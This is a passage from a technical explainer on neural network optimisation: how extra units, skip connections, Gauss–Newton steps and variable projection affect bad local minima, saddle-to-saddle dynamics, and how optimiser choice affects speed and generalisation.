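- the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss averages over their full distribution;
- the teacher's output weights are positive, and its directions lie in one plane, though the inputs may have any dimension;
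- the student has a trainable linear skip connection and at least as many hidden units as the teacher;
- the student's output weights at the local minimum are non-negative.

The student can still have negative output weights during training, and the theorem does not rule out bad minima where some of them are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem also holds when the teacher's directions do not lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of directions around a circle.

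The proof uses the identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The skip connection accounts for all the z/2 terms, so the remaining units compute |z|/2, and a direction and its opposite are equivalent. At a bad minimum, exactly one teacher direction would have to lie between each pair of neighbouring student directions around the circle. That is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher. If they have equally many, rotating all the student units the same way while adjusting their masses lowers the loss.

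The guarantee is weaker for finite datasets. It covers only local minima that have the lowest loss within some fixed radius, and how closely the data must resemble a Gaussian distribution depends on that radius.

### Can one special unit remove every bad minimum?

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, prove what the title promises for an unusual kind of unit. They add an exponential unit to a network f and penalise its output weight a:

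f(x) + a · exp(w · x + b), with penalty λa²/2.

The theorem covers binary classification with a smooth version of the hinge loss. The original network can have any architecture, provided it can classify every training example correctly. Every local minimum of the modified loss is then a global minimum. At each one, the new unit is switched off and the remaining weights are a global minimum of the original loss.

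The proof has two steps. At a critical point the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. Multiplying the first by a and subtracting the second leaves λa² = 0, so a = 0. With a = 0, changes to w and b do not affect the loss, so at a local minimum the derivative with respect to a must be zero for all nearby w and b as well. If g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th prediction, this means

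Σ_i g_i exp(w · x_i + b) = 0

for a whole range of w. For distinct inputs this is possible only if every g_i is zero, so the functional gradient vanishes and the fit is optimal.

Kawaguchi and Kaelbling extend the result to regression, several classes and any differentiable convex loss, with one exponential unit per output. However, if the network cannot make every g_i zero on distinct inputs, the modified loss has no local minima, so "every local minimum is global" is true only because there are none. This happens with cross-entropy and one correct label per example, because no finite scores make the functional gradient zero.

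Training on the modified loss can then make the exponential unit's parameters diverge. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling prove that if the original weights stay at a suboptimal setting, the loss has no local minimum with respect to these parameters. A descent method must therefore either move the original weights towards a global minimum or let the new parameters grow without limit. To detect divergence, they suggest monitoring the size of the new parameters.

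The two-point example shows how this can happen. If we leave the two ReLU units at the stuck point and add an exponential unit with w = −B, b = B and a = e^(−2B), the new unit outputs exp(−B(1 + x)), which is 1 at x = −1 and e^(−2B) at x = 1. As B grows, both the error and the penalty approach zero. But the ReLU units still do not fit the point at x = −1, so removing the exponential unit brings the loss back to ½. Keeping it is no better, because it outputs e^B at x = −2, which is about 148 for B = 5.

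A short reply by Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, shows that the trick does not depend on neural networks. For any loss L whose lowest value is zero, they define

L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ) · (1 + (a·e^b − 1)²) + λa².

L̃ has critical points only where L(θ) = 0. But at a bad minimum of L, setting a = e^(−b) and letting b grow lowers L̃ towards L(θ). A bad minimum with loss ½ therefore becomes a path to infinity along which L̃ approaches ½. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave readers to decide whether removing minima in this way is "trivial, deep, or both".

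Such paths also exist in ordinary networks. Liang and colleagues (2019) give the example of the linear network loss (xyz − 1)², which has no bad local minima. Along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss decreases towards 1 as k grows, although its lowest value is 0. The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) also treats such paths as a limitation of results that eliminate bad minima.

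Liang and colleagues then construct a network with neither problem. Its one hidden layer has at least one more unit than there are training examples, and each unit outputs the square of a ReLU. A cubic penalty on every weight makes the loss grow in all directions, so no path of decreasing loss leads to infinity. For almost all sufficiently small penalty strengths, every local minimum classifies all the training examples correctly, though it may not have the lowest possible loss. The result requires both the extra width and the penalty. They note that width alone can rule out only strict bad minima, where every nearby point has a higher loss.

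## Can training follow the functional gradient more closely?

Extra units and skip connections change the loss landscape. We can instead keep the network and change the training step. Ordinary gradient descent moves the outputs in the direction −Kr, where K is the tangent kernel, and this can differ a lot from −r, the direction straight towards the targets. A Gauss–Newton step looks for the parameter change δ whose first-order effect on the outputs, Jδ, is as close as possible to −r:

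minimise ‖Jδ + r‖² over δ.

The smallest solution of this least-squares problem is δ = −(JᵀJ)†Jᵀr, where † denotes the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix where possible and gives zero elsewhere. To first order, this step changes the outputs by −Pr, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space.

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in the 1990s, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the function rather than the parameters. For squared error, with distances measured on the outputs, it gives the same step as Gauss–Newton. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (Nouy and Somacal, 2026) describes the general case, in which the step follows the projection of the functional gradient for any chosen inner product between functions. It also relates natural gradient descent to Newton's method, which uses the full matrix of second derivatives,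 while Gauss–Newton keeps only the term JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters.

### The projected step in the two-point example

At w = (1, −0.5) and c = (0.5, 0.4), the residual r is (−0.5, −0.8). The tangent space is the whole plane, so the projection leaves r unchanged and the step points straight at the targets. A step of size 0.1 should move the outputs from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.28), and it moves them to about (0.551, 0.288). The ordinary gradient step of the same size gave (0.564, 0.234).

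A full step overshoots and lands at about (1.08, 1.76), because the outputs are not linear in the parameters. The loss still falls quickly, from 0.445 to 0.293 after one step, 0.0034 after two, and about 0.000001 after three.

Projected steps also leave saddles faster. In the slope example f(x) = abx, suppose training starts near the saddle at a = b = 0.1, where the slope is 0.01 and the target slope is 1. With step size 0.01, an ordinary gradient step raises the slope to 0.0102, and a Gauss–Newton step raises it to 0.022. The parameter gradient is small there because J is small, and the factor (JᵀJ)† in the Gauss–Newton step compensates.

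Compensation is impossible at the stuck point, where the outputs are (1, 0), because the residual r is perpendicular to the tangent space. Its projection Pr onto that space is therefore zero, and the parameters don't change.

### Why a preconditioner cannot remove a critical point

Many optimisers multiply the parameter gradient by a matrix M, called a preconditioner, before taking a step:

θ → θ − ηM∇L(θ).

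If M is nonsingular, M∇L(θ) is zero only when ∇L(θ) is zero, so the method has the same stationary points as gradient descent. M changes the path that training takes but not the loss at any θ, so each stationary point keeps its type, and bad local minima remain.

In a network with redundant parameters, JᵀJ is singular, but the conclusion still holds for the pseudoinverse because (JᵀJ)†Jᵀr is zero exactly when Jᵀr is zero. Software often adds a small multiple of the identity to make the matrix invertible, and uses (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ instead. The damped step approaches the projected step as λ goes to zero and, with a suitably rescaled step size, the ordinary gradient step as λ grows.

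With momentum, each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. A run that starts at rest at the stuck point still never moves, but a run that reaches a minimum with some speed may pass through it. Nouy and Somacal add momentum to natural gradient descent partly for this reason. The velocity from the last step is a change of function in the old tangent space, so they project it onto the new tangent space before adding the next gradient.

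Nouy and Somacal tested several momentum versions of natural gradient descent on small networks. In predicting a chaotic time series with ten sigmoid units, most versions needed less than half the iterations and time of plain natural gradient descent. On a classification task with nine clusters of points, they needed about half the iterations but saved only about 20% of the time. Momentum also helped on two differential equations, although on one of them the versions based on Nesterov's method diverged or gained nothing until the researchers reduced the momentum. The experiments measured the time to reach a given error, not how often runs escaped from local minima, so the researchers' argument about escape remains untested.

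### A convergence theorem and what it assumes

Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, prove that a method built on Gauss–Newton steps can come close to the best function of all. The method works in rounds. Starting from the current function f_n, each round minimises

(1/2τ)‖f − f_n‖² + L(f)

over the functions that the network can compute. A small τ keeps the new function close to the old one. For the loss ½‖f − y‖², the exact solution without a network is (f_n + τy)/(1 + τ), which covers a fraction τ/(1 + τ) of the remaining distance to the target. The network approximates each such move by following a Gauss–Newton flow.

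According to the theorem, the network stays within a distance δ of the exact sequence at every round. Since the exact sequence converges to the target, the network's error eventually comes down to about δ. No particular width is required, but the theorem has strong conditions:

- The network is twice continuously differentiable, and its Jacobian changes at a bounded rate.
- The smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ stays above a fixed positive number throughout training.
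- Parameters outside a small ball around the current ones give functions at least some fixed distance away.
- The remaining loss, the step τ and the curvature of the function set are small enough in relation to one another.
- In each round, the network's best move is within ε of the exact move, where ε < τδ/(1 + τ) for squared error.

The eigenvalue condition requires every small parameter change to change the function. This excludes ReLU networks, where rescaling a unit's weights can leave the function unchanged, and points where two units are identical. On a finite dataset, it also excludes networks with more parameters than predictions. The two-point example violates the condition everywhere.

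Taken literally, the distance condition fails for any network with two different hidden units, because swapping them moves the parameters far away without changing the function. This looks fixable, since a continuous flow cannot jump to the swapped copy.

The last condition excludes bad minima. If the flow stops at a function with residual r, the exact move from there has length τ‖r‖/(1 + τ), but the network's move has length zero, so the condition forces ‖r‖ < δ. For example, the single sigmoid unit with targets 0.3 and 0.7 has a bad minimum near w = 8.47, where JᵀJ is positive and ‖r‖ is about 0.7. The theorem applies there only if δ is larger than 0.7, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem therefore assumes much of the convergence by assuming that the network can follow each exact move, and the proof shows that Gauss–Newton flow uses this ability.

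Zheng and colleagues compared Gauss–Newton with other optimisers inside the same scheme of rounds. Among these were L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients, and SOAP, a preconditioned relative of Adam. The final training losses on three regression tasks with tanh networks were:

| Task | Gauss–Newton | L-BFGS | SOAP | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x², 10 hidden units | 0.00033 | 0.0025 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
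| Sum of ten cosines, 32 hidden units | 0.00075 | 0.00053 | 0.00035 | 0.0056 |
| California house prices, 32 hidden units | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.050 |

Gauss–Newton was clearly best only on the first task. There, the smallest singular value of J stayed around 0.01 under Gauss–Newton but fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ under the other optimisers. So the eigenvalue condition can hold along a Gauss–Newton run, at least for a network with 31 parameters trained on 256 examples. Gauss–Newton also reached the lowest loss on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, ahead of Adam and L-BFGS, but the theorem does not cover that case because the network had more parameters than predictions and needed damping.

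### Adding units where the network cannot follow

When the projection of r is zero, the only remedy is a larger tangent space. The residual splits into r = Pr + r⊥, where no small parameter change can reduce r⊥. Verbockhaven and colleagues, in *Growing Tiny Networks*, call r⊥ the expressivity bottleneck. Adding a unit with input weights w and output weight 0 leaves the function unchanged but adds a column to J. Training the output weight then reduces the loss to first order if the first variation G(w) is not zero.

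Choosing new components by the functional gradient is older than its use in growing networks. Gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman developed around 2000, builds a predictor as a sum of simple functions, often small decision trees. Each round fits a new function to −r and adds a multiple of it, leaving the earlier functions unchanged. If the simple functions are ReLU units, each round searches for a w that makes |G(w)| large relative to the size of the unit's outputs.

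At the function where gradient descent stops, |G(w)| is largest at w = −1 among input weights of size at most 1, and the best output weight there is 1, as we found earlier. **Boosting therefore places the new unit at w = −1 and fits both data points in one round.**

The conditional-gradient method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, makes the same choice of unit but handles the old ones differently. It minimises a convex loss over a bounded convex set, here the measures over hidden units with total variation at most R. Each step finds the best single unit of weight R for the linearised loss, then mixes it with the current solution. With R = 2, the new unit gives the outputs (0, 2), and the best mixture with (1, 0) is

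0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 2) = (0.6, 0.8).

The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 but does not reach zero, because the mixture also shrinks the old units. The next step lowers it only to 0.069. However, the total weight never exceeds R, whereas boosting has no such limit unless one is added.

If units have biases and a common activation function, adding some new unit can always improve an imperfect fit to distinct inputs. But finding the best new ReLU unit is NP-hard, and the same search problem makes the convex formulation slow to solve.

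### Deciding when to grow

Florido Gomez and Rivaud (2026), in *CAGE-NAS*, use the projection to decide when a network should grow. Let g be the part of the functional gradient that the network can follow, usually with some damping. The method continues to train the current network as long as

‖g − r‖ / ‖g‖ < ½.

Without damping, this ratio is ‖r⊥‖/‖Pr‖, and the test passes only if the projection of r onto the tangent space has more than 80% of the squared length of r. For the squared-error loss, passing the test also guarantees that the loss decreases for a range of step sizes, provided the network carries out the chosen change of function.

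The test can call for growth before training gets stuck. Suppose both input weights in the two-point example are 1 and both output weights are 0.25. The outputs are (0.5, 0) and the residual is (−0.5, −1). The parameter gradient is not zero, so gradient descent would continue to the stuck point, but parameter updates can reduce only the first component of the residual. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, which is high enough for the test to call for growth.

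Before growing the network, the method also attempts a longer, curved move by training a copy towards the reflection of the current outputs in the targets. It accepts the result if the change in outputs is within 30 degrees of the desired direction. At the stuck point, the reflected target is (1, 2), so the copy's residual is (0, −2). This is still perpendicular to the tangent space, so the copy does not move either.

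For a deeper network, the method tries one extra unit in each hidden layer, without changing the network's function, and compares the resulting ratios. Unlike boosting, it does not search for the best input weights. In the two-point example, a new unit with w = −1 lowers the ratio to 0 and allows a step straight to the targets, but one with w = 1 changes nothing, so the method would have to add another.

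Florido Gomez and Rivaud started with three hidden layers of two units each and let the network grow to at most 600 parameters on a synthetic regression task with 1,024 training examples. They ran four seeds and compared the results with 76,646 fixed architectures within the same budget. Every grown network had a lower test error than over 99.8% of the fixed ones. When they retrained the final architectures from scratch, the test error was higher for three of the four seeds, so growth seems to have helped find good weights as well as a good size.

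This evidence is encouraging but very small-scale, and the test becomes uninformative for large networks. Once J has as many independent columns as there are predictions, the tangent space contains every possible residual and the undamped ratio is always zero. Florido Gomez and Rivaud acknowledge this limit and the computation needed to factorise the full Jacobian.

### Solving for the output weights exactly

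Variable projection, which Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra introduced in 1973, removes the output weights from the search. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the hidden units' outputs on the training inputs. For fixed hidden weights, the best output weights are c = Φ†y, so we can train the hidden weights alone on the reduced loss

R = ½‖y − ΦΦ†y‖².

The reduced loss is half the squared distance from the targets to the span of the columns of Φ. In the two-point example, it is zero whenever the two input weights have opposite signs.

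*Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (Dus, 2026) gives a condition under which every local minimum of the reduced loss is global. The columns of Φ must be linearly independent, and their derivatives with respect to the hidden weights must span every direction perpendicular to the columns. This is an overparameterisation assumption, since the network needs enough hidden weights to supply all those directions.

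Suppose a network with one hidden layer fits the data imperfectly, with residual r. Because the output weights are optimal, r is perpendicular to every column of Φ. By the assumption, some unit j has a derivative that is not perpendicular to r, so a small change to its hidden weights changes the inner product of its output with r.

- If c_j is not zero, this change alters the reduced loss to first order, so the point is not critical.
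- If c_j is zero, the current fit does not use unit j. The change leaves that fit available and gives unit j an output pattern that can reduce r, so the loss falls once we solve for the output weights again.

In either case the point is not a local minimum. The argument relies on each unit having its own hidden weights. Dus states the theorem for any architecture, but the condition is too weak when units share parameters. For instance, if one parameter θ controls the two columns (cos θ, 0, sin θ, 0) and (0, cos θ, 0, sin θ), and the target is (1, 0, 0, 2), the condition holds for every θ. The theorem would then allow critical points only at zero loss or at a global maximum, but the reduced loss, ½(4 − 3 sin²θ), has a critical point at its minimum of ½.

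Dus also shows that if the features are smooth enough, the inputs are drawn at random, and there are enough hidden weights, the condition holds with probability 1 at any given setting of those weights. But the landscape theorem requires the condition to hold at every setting, including those where two units coincide and Φ loses rank.

Variable projection does not remove the stuck point. With both input weights equal to 1, both columns of Φ are (1, 0), and so are their derivatives. The missing direction is (0, 1), so neither part of the condition holds. For all nearby positive input weights, f(−1) is 0 whatever the output weights are, so the reduced loss is ½ throughout the neighbourhood. Dus proposes a regularised version for features that lose rank, but a penalty on the output weights cannot make an inactive unit respond at x = −1.

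Variable projection removes other bad minima, such as the one where a sigmoid network is stuck at loss 1/3 on three data points because its units are identical, with input weight 0 and bias 1. If the input weights of three units are changed to 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the columns become independent, and output weights of about −1,100, −1,100 and 2,200 fit all three points exactly. Arbitrarily small changes to the input weights also allow an exact fit, though with very large output weights of opposite signs, so this point is no longer a local minimum.

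### An application to variational inference

In some problems, choosing a different loss lets training follow the functional gradient more closely. Variational inference approximates the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of an unknown quantity z given an observation x. In the amortised version, a network f takes any x and outputs the parameters of a simple distribution q(z; f(x)).

The most common method maximises the evidence lower bound. For a fixed probability model, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior p, which is the average of log(q/p) over q. This loss need not be convex even in the network's outputs. Suppose the posterior puts 80% of its weight on a normal distribution centred at −3 and 20% on one centred at 3, both with variance 1, and q is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The loss then has a global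 minimum of about 0.22 near −3 and a local minimum of about 1.6 near 3, which no change to the network's parameterisation can remove.

McNamara and colleagues, in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, instead average log(p/q) over the posterior. Up to a constant, the loss over all observations is

−E[log q(z; f(x))],

where the expectation is over pairs (x, z) simulated from the model. If q belongs to an exponential family with natural parameters η, then −log q equals A(η) − η · T(z) plus a term without η. Here T(z) is a list of statistics, such as z and z² for a normal distribution, and A is convex. It is strictly convex if the family has no redundant parameters, and the objective is then strictly convex in the function f.

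The functional gradient at x is the expected value of T(z) under q minus its expected value under the posterior. It acts as the residual and is zero only when the two expectations are equal. In the two-peak example, the only minimum is at the posterior mean, −1.8. The bad local minimum is gone, but q is now centred where the posterior has little weight, so a global optimum can be a poor approximation when the family is too simple.

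McNamara and colleagues use the tangent kernel to connect this result to training. In the limit where the kernel is positive definite and stays fixed, they give conditions under which the objective has a unique minimiser among the functions the kernel can produce, and they prove that gradient flow converges to it. The kernels of finite networks change during training, so the proof supports expecting nearly global solutions there but does not guarantee them. In their experiments with finite networks, the method did better than maximising the evidence lower bound, which often ended in shallow local optima. The two methods differ in their loss as well as in the route to its minimum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network's parameterisation.

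## How does the parameterisation affect speed and generalisation?

If we could train the outputs directly, gradient descent would move each prediction straight towards its target, with no bad local minima to get stuck in. But the result would only be a lookup table that memorises the training data. In the two-point example, f(1) and f(−1) both reach 1 while f(2) stays where it was, because nothing connects it to the other two outputs. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) also note in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* that optimising the outputs would be convenient, but a model needs parameters to make predictions on new data.

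### How a correction spreads to other inputs

A gradient step on the parameters also changes the output at new inputs, through the tangent kernel K. With w = (1, −0.5) and c = (0.5, 0.4), the output at x = 2, which is not in the training set, rises twice as fast as the output at x = 1. In a lookup table each output is its own parameter, so K(x, x_i) is zero for every new x.

Two networks that compute the same function can spread a correction differently. Suppose we give both hidden units a trainable bias that starts at 0. The network still computes the same function, but K(1, 1) rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and K(2, 1) from 2.5 to 2.75. The output at x = 2 now rises 1.83 times as fast as the output at x = 1, instead of twice as fast.

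If the kernel stays fixed until the training error is zero, the total change at x is

f(x) − f₀(x) = −k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r₀,

where f₀ is the initial function, r₀ the initial residual and k(x) the list of values K(x, x_i). Here f₀(2) = 1, so the final prediction at x = 2 would be 2 without biases and about 1.92 with them. Both networks start from the same function and fit the same data exactly, yet they generalise differently.

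### Plateaus without local minima

With a fixed kernel, the part of the residual along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). The eigenvalues in the example are 1.25 and 0.41, so the error at x = 1 would halve in 0.55 units of time and the error at x = −1 in 1.7. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the loss can stay almost constant for a long time even though the gradient is not zero and there is no local minimum nearby.

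We can produce such a plateau by shrinking the second unit to w = −0.01 and c = 0.01. The output at x = −1 is then 0.0001 and its kernel entry is 0.0002. With a fixed kernel, the error would take about 3,500 units of time to halve. But the kernel entry grows with the unit. Gradient flow keeps c and |w| equal, so the output s follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

It takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and then only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The loss curve is flat at first and then drops sharply.

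In wide networks, the large eigenvalues tend to belong to simple patterns. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites several analyses of infinitely wide networks in which the spectrum of the initial kernel strongly favours simple functions, at least for common architectures. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, lists evidence that ordinary networks also typically learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, and differences between class averages before correlations. Language models match the overall frequencies of words very early in training. The paper cautions that networks may instead be learning frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in real data may happen to be simple.

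### Training that moves from saddle to saddle

When all weights start small, training can go through several plateaus, each near a different saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain how this happens in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. Two identical hidden units receive identical gradients and stay identical, and a ReLU unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one, and the narrow network's critical points reappear in the wide one, usually as saddles. From such a saddle, training tends to bring one more unit into use and then approaches the next saddle, which is a critical point of the slightly larger network.

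The functions become more complex at each stage. Linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input.

In linear networks, the data determine the order of learning, because components with a stronger correlation between input and output grow faster. We can imitate this in the two-point example by raising the target at x = 1 to 2 and starting both units with weights of size 0.01. The output at x = 1 reaches half its target after 2.5 units of time, and the output at x = −1 does so after 4.6. Smaller initial weights lengthen the interval between these times.

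In a simplified attention model, the order depends on the random start instead. Each unit grows roughly like dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead grows quickly into a large one. Under this equation, a unit that starts at 0.02 blows up at time 50, when one that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations with three components of different strengths:

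- Extra width hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks, but it shortened the plateaus of the attention model, because with more units the largest initial values lie closer together.
- Making all three components equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks. The attention model still had plateaus.
- Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus.

Tanh networks with one hidden layer probably do not train this way in general, and networks with large random weights usually do not either. The analysis of the dynamics is partly heuristic and covers only networks with one hidden layer. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

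More is known about the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long it lasts if the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start at normal size. The gradient of each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights, so in a simple chain a small weight w grows at a rate proportional to Γw^(r−1). Here Γ is the length of the average of yx, which measures the linear correlation between targets and inputs. Integrating gives an escape time proportional to

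- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long for r = 2, 10 times for r = 3 and 100 times for r = 4. Rawal and DeWeese prove this law for tanh and other smooth activation functions that output zero when their input is zero. Changing the width or adding layers of normal size affects only the law's constant factor. To test the law, they fitted this constant at the smallest ε for each r from 1 to 6 and predicted the escape times at larger values of ε. The predictions agreed closely with simulations from 12 random starts.

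The law applies only when Γ is positive. In the two-point example, the target is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so Γ is zero and a tanh network trained on these points would need a different analysis.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which training can leave the saddle at the origin. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, a factor of 2 at layer 16. Deeper layers are therefore closer to rank one, so training starts with a simple function in these networks too.

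### When avoiding saddles hurts generalisation

Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, avoids much of this waiting. It replaces each weight matrix's update with one whose nonzero singular values are all approximately 1. For a product of two single weights, each weight therefore moves at a constant speed however small its gradient is, so small weights cause no plateau.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines a downside of this speed. In linear networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent learns components one at a time and needs time proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed and finishes each in time proportional to √s. It reaches a good fit sooner but skips the sequence of simpler functions that gradient descent passes through.

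In one experiment, a convolutional network learned to classify images of handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. On test images where the digit and pixel disagreed, the network relied mostly on the digit after training with stochastic gradient descent, and mostly on the pixel after training with Muon. But when the pixel was bright enough, Muon gave better accuracy on images without the pixel, so learning the strongest pattern first helps only if that pattern is the one we want.

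A second experiment used a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. The task was the same for every input-output pair, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both reached essentially zero training loss. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank about 4 that also worked on the other 35 pairs, while the simplified Muon did poorly on them. The difference therefore came entirely from the path that training took.

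### Exact functional steps in larger networks

The Gauss–Newton step, which projects the functional gradient onto the tangent space, also removes the differences in speed. If the Jacobian has full row rank, every part of the residual shrinks like e^(−t), whatever its eigenvalue. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent and Gauss–Newton take different paths to the same function, the one given by the formula with K⁻¹ above. By time 5, gradient descent has removed 99.3% of the error in a part with eigenvalue 1 but 4.9% in a part with eigenvalue 0.01, while Gauss–Newton has removed 99.3% of both. Fitting the second part faster helps if it is signal, but if it is noise, stopping gradient descent early gives better predictions.

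Exact Gauss–Newton steps normally require too much computation for large networks. Buffelli and colleagues made them feasible by using reversible networks, in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output. They trained a network with 12 million parameters on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one with 147 million on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

On a training set of only 1,024 images, with each step computed from all of them, Gauss–Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent. On the full datasets, with 1,024 images per step, it started well but soon stalled. Adam reached lower training and test losses on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even stochastic gradient descent eventually overtook Gauss–Newton.

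Each Gauss–Newton step greatly improved the fit to its own batch, but the improvement did not carry over to other images. A likely reason is that correcting an error of size 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ requires a parameter change of length 1/√λ. For λ = 0.0001 this length is 100, and such a large change can disturb predictions on many other images. Smaller learning rates, weight decay, the usual ways of regularising the pseudoinverse and training with Adam first all failed to solve the problem.

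Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, obtained much better results with language models of 45 and 150 million parameters. They compared how many steps each method needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25, using batches so large that larger ones would hardly reduce the number of steps. Full Gauss–Newton needed 54 steps, a version of it that treated each layer separately needed 78, and SOAP needed 292. Muon needed about 16 times as many steps as full Gauss–Newton.

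This advantage depends on the batch size. When all methods trained the 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Gauss–Newton performed about as well as SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stayed above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Gauss–Newton mainly reduces the number of steps that must run one after another, but the implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

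The most important difference between the two studies is probably the number of predictions per batch. A batch of 1,024 images with ten class scores each gives 10,240 predictions, which 147 million parameters can change almost independently. A language-model batch contains at least a million tokens, each with thousands of scores, so 150 million parameters cannot fit every prediction exactly. Each step has to change the parameters in ways that help many examples at once. Abreu and colleagues also solved for each step only approximately, using Muon. They then chose its length with a line search, which tries several lengths and keeps the best, and found this essential for stable training.

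### Does the kernel stay fixed?

Jacot and colleagues showed that the tangent kernel of a suitably scaled network stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. The loss is then effectively convex in the parameters too, and the formula with K⁻¹ describes how the network generalises.

The objection is that such a network cannot learn features. Its hidden units keep roughly their initial directions instead of turning towards the parts of the input that matter for the task. Zhao warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that a theorem about this regime may explain why training converges at large width without explaining how networks learn features.

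Measurements in finite networks support both views. In the CIFAR-10 network of Buffelli and colleagues, the kernel changed very little under stochastic gradient descent and Gauss–Newton but considerably under Adam, which also gave the best results. So whether the kernel stays fixed depends on the optimiser as well as the network. This architecture also makes the kernel less likely to change, because each block contains wide layers of random weights that training never adjusts.

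Buffelli and colleagues suggest that the nearly fixed kernel explains why Gauss–Newton generalised poorly. That can only be part of the explanation, because stochastic gradient descent also left the kernel almost unchanged and still overtook Gauss–Newton on CIFAR-10.

A fixed kernel fails for small initial weights. In the plateau example, it predicts that the error takes about 3,500 units of time to halve, but the actual time is 4.6. It fails because the small weights change by an amount comparable to their own size, which is also why Rawal and DeWeese reject the fixed-kernel description of the first plateau.

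The loss curve alone cannot show whether a network kept a fixed kernel or learned features. Zhang and colleagues found a smooth exponential decrease in the loss of a linear network that learned features, having started with large weights of exactly the required rank. Researchers often take that shape as a sign of a fixed kernel.

The language-model experiments of Abreu and colleagues suggest that a fixed tangent kernel can be useful over one long step, even if it cannot describe the whole of training. Each Gauss–Newton step trains a linearised copy of the network, whose kernel is fixed by construction, and then linearises the network again at the new weights. After a short warm-up with AdamW, 54 such steps were enough to reach the target loss.

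### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

The loss of an ordinary network is not convex in its parameters, but a bound from convex optimisation predicts the loss curves of language models surprisingly well. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the bound with the training of models of 124 and 210 million parameters. It focuses on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. A common schedule keeps the step size constant for most of training and then lowers it steadily to zero in a final phase called the cooldown. The loss drops suddenly when the cooldown begins.

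The bound limits how far the final loss of stochastic gradient descent can lie above the loss at a chosen comparison point. Let D be the distance from the starting parameters to that point, G a bound on the size of the gradients and T the number of steps. With the best constant step size, the bound is

(DG/√T) · √(1 + H),

where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(T − 1) grows like the logarithm of T. For 50,000 steps, the square root of 1 + H is about 3.5. A cooldown over the last 20% of training removes the logarithm and reduces this factor to about 2.2. Most of the reduction happens during the cooldown, so the bound shows the same sudden drop as the real loss curves.

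Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to choose step sizes. If a run of 50,000 steps is extended to 100,000, then according to the bound, the step size should be multiplied by 0.525 for the additional steps. In experiments, such adjustments lowered the validation loss by about 0.01. Without them, the longer runs would have needed 6% to 7% more training to reach the same loss.

The bound predicts that the best step size for a schedule that decreases throughout training is about twice the best step size for one with a 20% cooldown. The best step size in the experiments matched this prediction almost exactly, and the decreasing schedule reached a final loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

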